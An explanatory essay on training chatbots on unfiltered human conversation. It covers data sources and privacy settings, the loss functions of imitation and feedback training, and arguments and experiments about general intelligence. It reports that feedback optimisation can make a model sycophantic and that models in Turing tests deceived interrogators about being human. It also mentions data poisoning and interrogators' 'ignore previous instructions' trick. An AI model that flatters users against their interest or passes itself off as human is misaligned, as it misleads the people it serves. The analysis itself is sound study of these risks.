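# Safety of AI Systems Trained on Unfiltered Human Conversation

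## What is unfiltered conversational data, and how does a system learn from it?

Unfiltered conversational data is dialogue between people, or between people and chatbots, that developers use to train AI systems after removing little or none of the harmful or low-quality content. It includes forum threads, social media posts, logs of chats with assistants and messages from live users. Curated data, by contrast, is training text that someone has selected, cleaned or written to instructions.

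Conversation is plentiful and touches on nearly everything people know and argue about. Some people therefore expect it to help a system toward general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems rather than only converse well. Developers also have a commercial reason to train on it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers admit they have already scraped about as much English web text as they can get, and that more and more sites block their crawlers. This makes their own customers' chats an attractive source.

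The same material contains falsehoods, flattery and toxicity (language that is insulting, hateful, threatening or likely to drive people out of a conversation). It can also be sabotaged through data poisoning, in which someone plants text or feedback in the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. A system could also learn to manipulate people, which means influencing them by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons.

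### From raw to curated

Messages from live users are the least filtered source if a system learns from them before anyone has reviewed them. The best-known attempt at this is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. A complete copy of 4chan, an anonymous message board with very light moderation, is nearly as unfiltered. Reddit is more filtered because volunteer moderators delete posts and readers vote comments up and down, so even an unaltered copy reflects a good deal of human selection. Posts on a social network have likewise passed whatever moderation the network applies.

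Logs of chats with AI assistants are only partly unfiltered. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share, pairs unvetted human messages with replies from a heavily trained model. A new model that imitates the assistant's turns in such a log learns to write like the older chatbot rather than like the public.

Almost no deployed system learns from completely unfiltered data. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company collects public forums, blogs and posts, then filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that compile personal information. It adds material from partners, text from paid trainers and researchers, and a growing amount of synthetic text generated by its own models. King and colleagues, citing press reports, note that Google has licensed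 Reddit's data. Large models therefore do learn from forum conversations, but as part of a much larger, partly filtered dataset. OpenAI gives no figures for what its filters remove or miss, so it is hard to know how clean the data is. This kind of filtering often uses a safety classifier, a model that labels a message as safe or unsafe. It is disputed whether removing toxic text makes the resulting model safer.

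Conversation can enter a model's training at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers may then continue this prediction training on new text (continual pretraining) or train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape how the model behaves. OpenAI names its users as one source of its training information but does not tie their chats to any single stage.

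### Three routes from conversation to behaviour

**Imitation.** During pretraining a model adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. The pieces of text it predicts, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In OpenAI's illustration a sentence about a woman who doesn't turn left breaks off after "she turned". Early in training the model fills the gap more or less at random; after a great deal of text it favours "right", "around" or "back". Formally, for a text of T tokens, training minimises the loss

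L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1 to T,

where θ stands for the weights and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A high probability costs little and a low one costs a lot. The formula has no term for kindness or truth. A forum insult and a correct answer to a physics question count the same, token for token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners' questions draw insults in 10% of the training replies and civil answers in the other 90%. If we treat each reply as a single piece of text and the model gives insults probability p, its average loss on these replies is −0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln(1 − p). The derivative, −0.1/p + 0.9/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.1, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.33. A model that had cut its insults to 1% would have a higher loss, 0.47, and further training would raise the rate again.

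A chatbot that samples its replies at the predicted rates will then answer about one in ten such messages with an insult. Over ten of these messages, the chance of at least one insult is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This calculation assumes that the replies are independent, but in real conversation rudeness tends to come in runs. It also assumes that replies are sampled at random. In this toy example, a system that always gave the most likely reply would never insult anyone.

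**Optimisation for feedback.** User feedback means signals from the people who use a system, such as a thumbs-up, a correction or a complaint. Developers also pay raters for more systematic judgements. The data often consists of preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with the better one marked. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies. The standard version models the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward model's score. The chatbot then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly.

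Unlike imitation, which reproduces the rates in the data, this second procedure changes them. Under the drift penalty, the ideal new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the invented chatbot's civil answers score 3β higher than its insults, its insult rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one insult in ten turns falls from 65% to about 5%.

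The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If flattery makes up 10% of replies and scores 3β above a plain answer, its share rises to about 69%. This is one way a model can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A model trained to maximize approval can flatter far more often than the people in its training text, while a model that only imitates them flatters about as often as they do.

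**Reading at the time of answering.** A chatbot also takes in text at the moment it replies: the conversation so far, search results, notes from earlier chats. This text changes the answer but none of the weights. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* mentions two examples, replies that draw on Search results and a memory feature that refers back to a user's past chats. A hostile thread that turns up in a search can spoil one answer and leave no trace in the next conversation, unless a memory feature carries it over. (Activation steering leaves the weights alone as well, but no reading is involved: an engineer changes the model's internal signals while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait. Inference-time intervention is one form of it.)

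Deleting a chat can stop a system from consulting it, but does not undo its effect on the weights of a model already trained on it. Google says that when a user deletes a past Gemini chat, Gemini stops using it to personalise replies. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user of its chatbot Claude switches training off, new chats are kept out of future training, but old ones remain in training runs that have already begun and in models already trained on them.

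### What the large chatbots train on

Training on users' chats is now normal for consumer chatbots. King and colleagues coded 28 documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chat interface.

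More recent pages confirm the finding for OpenAI and Google. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn it off. Gemini's Keep Activity setting is on by default for users aged 18 or over, and while it is on, Google may use their chats to train generative models.

Anthropic is harder to classify. It used to train only on the chats of users who had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a choice about whether to allow training. New users make this choice at sign-up, and existing users had to make it in a pop-up to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025. King and colleagues count this as training by default with an opt-out, while Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* presents it as permission that the user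 gives. Which description is fairer depends largely on whether the switch that allows training is preset to on or off.

Public posts go into training too. The Swiss data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, found that X uses its members' posts by default to train and fine-tune the chatbot Grok, and that members have been able to refuse since July 16, 2024. However, PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Meta's users cannot opt out of having their public posts or their chats with Meta AI used for training.

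Business customers' chats are mostly kept out of training by default. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude their commercial services from their consumer rules, and King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which organisations get privacy by default while the public must ask for it. The chats used for training therefore come mainly from private individuals.

Clicking a feedback button can override a user's refusal to share chats for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training even after the user has opted out. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. When a user submits feedback to Anthropic, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This affects what the models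 learn because people who give feedback are not a random sample of users, and presumably they give it when an answer has pleased or annoyed them. Anthropic may also train its safeguard models on conversations that its safety review has flagged.

Paid reviewers often read users' conversations before a model learns from them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology outlet 404 Media on September 14, 2026, is the most detailed account so far of this work at OpenAI, which is known internally as Project Lily. Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, the article reports that hundreds of contractors read users' conversations with ChatGPT, sometimes in full, and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from talking as if it were a person.

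International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises the procedure from the same investigation. A reviewer writes down what the user was trying to do, then rates several versions of the reply from one to seven. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's earlier interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes includes the user's location. Usernames are hidden and a filter removes names, addresses and phone numbers, but OpenAI concedes that the filter can miss identifying details, particularly in short chats.

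Several scored replies to one prompt convert easily into preference pairs, so Project Lily looks like material for feedback optimisation. This is an inference, because the press accounts do not describe the training step. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary, also notes that the documents do not identify the model. If the inference is right, the model learns from contractors' scores of replies to users' prompts, and would not learn to imitate an abusive user's own words.

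Other companies do similar work, and it began before 2026. Anthropic told 404 Media, according to The Insider, that its reviewers read real chats only from users who have the model-improvement setting on. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which are curated data in the full sense. Nieman Lab profiled a freelance journalist who found such work in 2024 through the gig platform Outlier, rating replies in anonymised chats from products like ChatGPT and Meta AI.

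Few users seem to know that people review their conversations. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably would not imagine a contractor analysing what they write. OpenAI and Google had disclosed human review before the leak. King and colleagues found it in both companies' policies in 2025, but they also found that OpenAI's descriptions of its practices were spread over at least six documents.

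The ratings have limits as a teaching signal. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports one reviewer's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Reviewers mostly judge tone and whether the reply answers the question. They flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a wrong answer that is modest and well phrased could score well unless another team catches it.

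## Why would learning from conversation lead to general intelligence?

Some people hope that a system which learns from enough conversation will come to think. People often conflate the claim that conversation is a good test of general intelligence with the claim that it is a good source of it. These claims need separate arguments, because a system could pass a conversational test after learning mostly from something else, or learn from conversation for years and still fail the test. The mathematician Alan Turing made a case for each claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

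### Turing's test and Turing's child

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Turing also forecast that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this often-quoted forecast was separate from the test's criterion.

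The argument that passing Turing's test is good evidence of general intelligence has two premises. The first is that typed questions can cover almost any field of human endeavour (Turing's samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem). The second is that a machine that can answer well on any topic the interrogator chooses must have abilities about as broad as a person's. Failing the test would prove little, since Turing concedes that a machine might think very differently from a human and fail for that reason.

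The second premise is the weak one, because it depends on the interrogator asking hard questions. Turing's own example also hints at a problem, which is that a machine has to hide some of its ability in order to pass. The sample answer to 34957 + 70764 comes after thirty seconds and is 105621, which is too low by 100.

Turing also proposed a way to build such a machine. He guessed that playing the imitation game well would take about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, writing that much would take some sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. He argued that rewards and punishments alone would be too slow, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In modern terms, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit,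 while a one-sentence correction can identify the mistake. The teacher therefore needs a language, which seems to be the article's best argument for learning from conversation.

Turing's argument is about teaching, though, and most unfiltered conversation is not teaching. He attributes the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and other experience that does not count as education, and most unfiltered conversation belongs in the last category. He imagines that the machine might accept everything its teacher says as true, which is workable with one honest teacher but reckless with the public. He also offers little evidence. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He could not decide whether to start with abstract work such as chess or by teaching a machine with good sense organs to speak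 English, and he wanted people to try both.

### What it takes to predict a speaker

Turing proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child, but a language model in pretraining has only transcripts to learn from. The modern argument for learning from transcripts is that what people say depends on what they know, believe and want. Training penalises bad predictions, so it should push a model to keep track of what speakers know and want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defends a cautious version of this view, that models can imperfectly infer something about a writer's beliefs and goals from the text so far.

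Training on conversation rewards a model for keeping track of what other people know. Suppose people on a forum are advising travellers on how to reach an airport during a rail strike, and half of the advisers know about the strike. Those who know recommend a taxi 90% of the time, and the others recommend one 10% of the time. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart can do no better than give "taxi" a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A model that works out from earlier messages who knows about the strike can reduce the loss to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325. Tracking what each adviser knows therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.368.

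Unfortunately, training equally rewards any shortcut that predicts the text as well as understanding does. If everyone who knows about the strike has used the word "strike" earlier in the thread, a model can lower its loss by looking for that word, without representing what anyone knows. It will then fail when somebody writes "the drivers have walked out". So although understanding would lower the loss, training may produce a shortcut instead.

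Unfiltered data may have an advantage here, because shortcuts fail more often when the text is varied, and raw conversation is full of people who lie, misread each other, argue at cross purposes or hide what they want. Textbooks have far fewer cases where what a person says differs from what they know. This advantage is a conjecture, and it has to be weighed against the worry that a model must also learn the lies to predict the liars. The argument also doesn't favour conversation over other text in general. Predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program also rewards a model for working out what is going on, probably with fewer distractions.

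### Correction and shared goals

Children learn to talk by talking with people who correct them and want to get something done together, not from transcripts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to argue that models should learn from their users. Users often respond to a poor reply by explaining what was wrong with it. Their explanation addresses the model's own mistake, which text written in advance cannot do. A system that learns from these messages could therefore correct faults that imitation leaves in place.

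The comparison is limited because users are often less able or willing to teach than parents are. A parent usually knows the right word for the dog, wants the child to learn it, and will still be there next year. Users often ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they cannot correct a mistake the system states confidently. They also want help with an immediate problem, which may have nothing to do with making the system more capable, and they may be joking or hostile. Jin and colleagues report that filtering for quality was essential to make use of such noisy data, so their result supports learning from selected interactions more than learning from unfiltered conversation.

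### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text is enough to learn meaning. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker uses expression e to convey communicative intent i. Intents are usually about something outside language. Training data that consists only of form contains the e of each pair but never the i, so they conclude that a system trained on it cannot learn the relation between the two.

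In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns how B tends to answer A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a homemade coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise, because A reads meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to fight it off with a few sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

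The obvious reply is that this octopus has read too little. It can't learn about bears from two islanders who never discuss them, whereas a large model's training text contains plenty about bears, sticks and self-defence. In 2020 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the bear message, and it produced nonsense. A current chatbot will give sensible advice, so the argument has not held up well as a forecast about behaviour. A defender can answer that a system that assembles good advice from other people's words still doesn't understand what they mean. That position is coherent, but it no longer predicts that the system will fail at anything, and it is mostly irrelevant to whether the system can solve unfamiliar problems.

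There is also experimental evidence that a model can learn more from form alone than Bender and Koller allow. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. The researchers used classifiers on the model's internal signals to identify which squares held which pieces. When they altered those signals to describe a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So a model can recover hidden facts from sequences of symbols, at least in a game where those facts fully determine which moves are legal. Facts constrain conversation much less tightly, since thousands of people can repeat the same false claim without breaking any rule that would reveal the error.

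The octopus argument holds only in a narrower form, for things that people seldom put into words. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) mentions a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about the physical experience of climbing.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks this gap is decisive. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In talks, he has supported this view with a rough estimate of how much data a child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves deliver about two million bytes a second, or around 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large model, and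 more than anyone could read in many lifetimes. He would rather build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world.

Counting bytes probably exaggerates LeCun's case, since one second of video looks much like the next. Turing had already answered the objection with the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child but still got an education because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case shows only that a mind can manage with few senses. LeCun's argument remains strongest for physical skills and is weaker for mathematics or programming, where most of what matters is already in symbols.

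### Fluency and reasoning

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) accept that models learn a great deal from text but doubt that fluent text is evidence of thought. They distinguish formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (the ability to use language to get things done). Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

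"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" draws on evidence from the human brain to argue that language and reasoning are separate abilities. The brain regions that respond strongly to language respond little when people do arithmetic or logic, and some patients who have lost most of their language through brain damage can still calculate and play chess. A system that uses language well may therefore still reason poorly. The models reviewed in the paper were close to human in formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of language) but uneven in functional competence (using language to reason and get things done). The paper argues that closing the gap would probably take something beyond predicting words, such as specialised training or separate modules for reasoning.

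One can object that separate machinery for language and reasoning in the adult brain is weak evidence about how that machinery developed. People learn much of their mathematics and logic through language, and a model might learn to reason from text even if the human brain keeps the two apart. The findings of patchy performance are also out of date. Still, the explanation that Mahowald and colleagues gave for them has held up better, because developers improved performance largely by adding the kind of extra training the researchers had called for, including reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on problems with checkable answers.

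### Does imitation stop at what people know?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) agree that learning from human text has given models a "sweeping level of generality", but they doubt that it can take models beyond human ability. They argue that most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system has run out or soon will, that this data can't contain theorems and discoveries that nobody has made yet, and that a system which only imitates people also inherits their mistakes. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments and looking at the results.

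Learning from ratings does not solve the problem. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater approves or rejects an answer before anybody has seen its consequences. OpenAI's contractors do this when they score ChatGPT's replies. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the result of a proof check. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Physics World reports that Silver made the same case in a talk in Heidelberg, arguing that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does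 not show how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

The best answer is that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. The loss can therefore keep falling as the model improves well beyond the writer's ability.

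This is correct about the training objective, but a model that meets the objective won't necessarily give better answers. If asked a hard question in the style of a forum, a perfect predictor would give the answer a forum member would probably give, which is often wrong. Any greater ability would stay hidden until other training, such as training with a grounded reward, brought it out. Training may also never reach the level of ability that the objective would reward.

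Silver and Sutton's argument also has limits. It concerns superhuman ability, so it does not count against the claim that conversation could produce a system about as general as a person. AlphaProof also needed human proofs to start. And they do not rule out conversation as a source of experience. They note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, and they count a person's report of how a cake tasted as a grounded reward, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe. Some user feedback, such as "I ran your code and it crashed", meets this standard. It is unclear how much of ordinary conversation does, since few people come back to tell a chatbot whether its advice worked.

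### What a pass in the Turing test shows

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's test as an experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which first circulated in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the research platform Prolific. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, then said which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median of only eight messages each.

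The machines were two strong models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and two weaker baselines, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

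| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. This rule is lenient when the sample is small. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, assuming the games are independent. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is clearer, because interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

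Even with more time, interrogators usually mistook the language models for the human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, in which interrogators picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The result also doesn't seem to depend on English, since *Cultural Competence in Context* reports a pass in Finnish, a language with much less training text.

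So the machines can pass, but Turing's second premise needs an interrogator who probes widely, and most of these did not. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or tried a stock trick such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions, though it is unclear whether these tactics helped or skilled interrogators just happened to use them.

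The persona results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same weights in every game, yet a description of a character raised its score from 36% to 73%. Its ability to solve problems can hardly have doubled. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, which cannot solve problems at all. Interrogators who judged correctly often chose the witness who didn't know something that any AI should know, so a wrong answer, like the sum in Turing's example, can help a machine pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and adds that the models could act human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

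A model could pick up slang, typos and a plausible account of one's weekend from forums and chats. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about love or the wind on one's face were poor tests because the training data contains so much writing about them. Their study is therefore decent evidence that models have learned to talk like people, and it also shows that they can deceive people about what they are, but it is weak evidence that they have learned to think from the same material.

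### Where frontier systems stand

Problems that a system has not seen before provide better evidence about general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, a little like video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the fair basis for comparison with other models, and 99.9% on a set-up that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra also scored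 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems.

In February 2026, before these results, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already are general intelligences by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's university summary of the article, they treat ordinary conversation as the lowest of three tiers of evidence. The next tier requires expert work across several fields, including olympiad gold medals, and the top tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that models have reached the lower two tiers, and that requiring the top one would disqualify nearly every human. This use of conversation is more modest than Turing's and easier to defend, because it doesn't treat small talk as evidence of mathematical ability.

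The scores make it hard to argue that systems which began by predicting text can only be fluent, but they are little evidence that conversation is the cause. Dialogue is only one part of the training mix, and developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so dialogue could have contributed a lot or almost nothing to a high score on ARC-AGI-3. To find out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, replace the dialogue in one of them with the same amount of other text, and compare them on unfamiliar problems. None of the works above does this. Jin and colleagues come closest. They found better reasoning scores after training on users' corrections, but the users were simulated. The "brain rot" study of 2025 found worse reasoning scores after further training on junk posts from social media.

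## Do models become more capable when they train on raw conversation?

Models have become somewhat more capable by learning from people's reactions to a chatbot's answers, but the data needed heavy filtering first. Training models to predict the next token in social media posts has made them worse. These experiments are small. The successful ones used a user's message as criticism of an answer, while the ones that made models worse trained them to write the message itself.

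### What users write after an answer

WildChat, the public log of conversations with ChatGPT, is the main source for research on learning from users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, so the users were reacting to models that are now far behind the frontier. Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages into five kinds.

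| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Feedback is common in long conversations. After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages are new attempts with feedback, although the average conversation has only 2.54 turns. These messages are short, averaging 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request. For example, one user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay replied "i said 2000 + word".

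How much a model could learn from the log depends on what counts as feedback. One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a user who asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, and then asked how different social classes there would see it. That is a natural next question and doesn't obviously mean that the first answer was poor. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a stricter definition and classed 10,000 follow-up messages from the same log as 17% negative feedback, 1% positive and 82% neutral. If we leave first requests out of Jin and colleagues' figures, about 36% of follow-ups contain feedback, twice the 18% in *WildReward*.

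The two teams even treat some follow-up questions in opposite ways. Jin and colleagues use the question about the hood as a reason to improve the first answer, while Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as a mild sign of satisfaction. Both teams found very little praise. Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfied users often leave without comment, but users who have given up leave too, and the log doesn't show why a user left.

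### From a complaint to a preference pair

Jin and colleagues turned feedback into training data mainly through "user-guided rewrites." For example, a user might ask for summer camp themes and then ask for more creative ones. The model then revises its first answer using the user's second message. The two answers form a preference pair, with the revision marked as better. The prompt for the revision also includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, so the model should not automatically learn to comply with harmful demands.

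The model also gets a "persona", a list of up to five points about how the user likes answers. A language model writes this list from the user's earlier messages. Users differ a lot on some of these points. In a sample of 5,000 users, 59.8% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24.1% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a conversation x, a persona p, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

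L = −E[ log σ( β · ( log [π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)] − log [π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p)] ) ) ]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β controls how sharply the loss responds to a preference, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and E is the average over all pairs. At the start, the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the original answer, then with β = 1 (an invented value) the loss falls to −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. Because p appears in every term, the model can learn which answer suits which kind of user.

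Many requests never get any feedback. For these, the researchers sampled 64 candidate answers, scored them with a reward model that was also given the persona, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

Before any of this, the researchers filtered the data heavily. They dropped non-English messages, conversations of more than ten turns, and users with more than 100 conversations, who were often running automated prompts. They also required at least three conversations per user and used a language model to pick out users who gave meaningful feedback. This left 1,268 users for the rewrites. The researchers then used a reward model to reject revisions that scored worse than the original answer, and further rules to remove pairs that seemed to come from unclear prompts.

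Some of the users' criticism in the data must also have been paired with answers that did not deserve it. The researchers were training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and did not want it to learn from ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. The user who complained about the length of an essay had read ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's replacement may have been longer or shorter.

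### How much the users contributed

The trained models did much better than the original Llama on all three main tests. In UserEval, the team's own test, OpenAI's o3 model predicts whether a given user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests of following instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures adjust for reply length, and the UserEval figures come from runs in which the model didn't see the persona when answering.

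| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Candidates ranked without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Candidates ranked with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

On the two standard tests, the model gained nearly as much when it rewrote its answers without seeing users' feedback, which added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Personas also made almost no difference on these tests. Feedback added more on UserEval, 5.7 points, which makes sense because that test rewards fitting an answer to a particular person. Ten human judges each rated 50 turns and preferred the two user-trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

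So real conversations were useful largely as a source of varied questions, and much of the training signal came from a reward model. That reward model, Athene-RM-8B, is a conventional one of the kind that developers train on curated preference pairs. When the researchers used it to filter the user-guided rewrites, training on them raised scores by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones. Without filtering, the gains shrank to 2.5 and 3.3 points. (The main results tables imply gains of about 22 points on both measures, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the drop without filtering is much larger than this discrepancy.) The researchers attribute the smaller gains to low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicts what the user had asked for earlier.

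The gain in reasoning is the result most relevant to general intelligence. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Training covered only mathematics, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%.

However, the reasoning experiment used a simulated user, because the researchers found no public dataset of people discussing hard reasoning problems with a chatbot. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which human annotators had checked every step. The simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model revised the solution.

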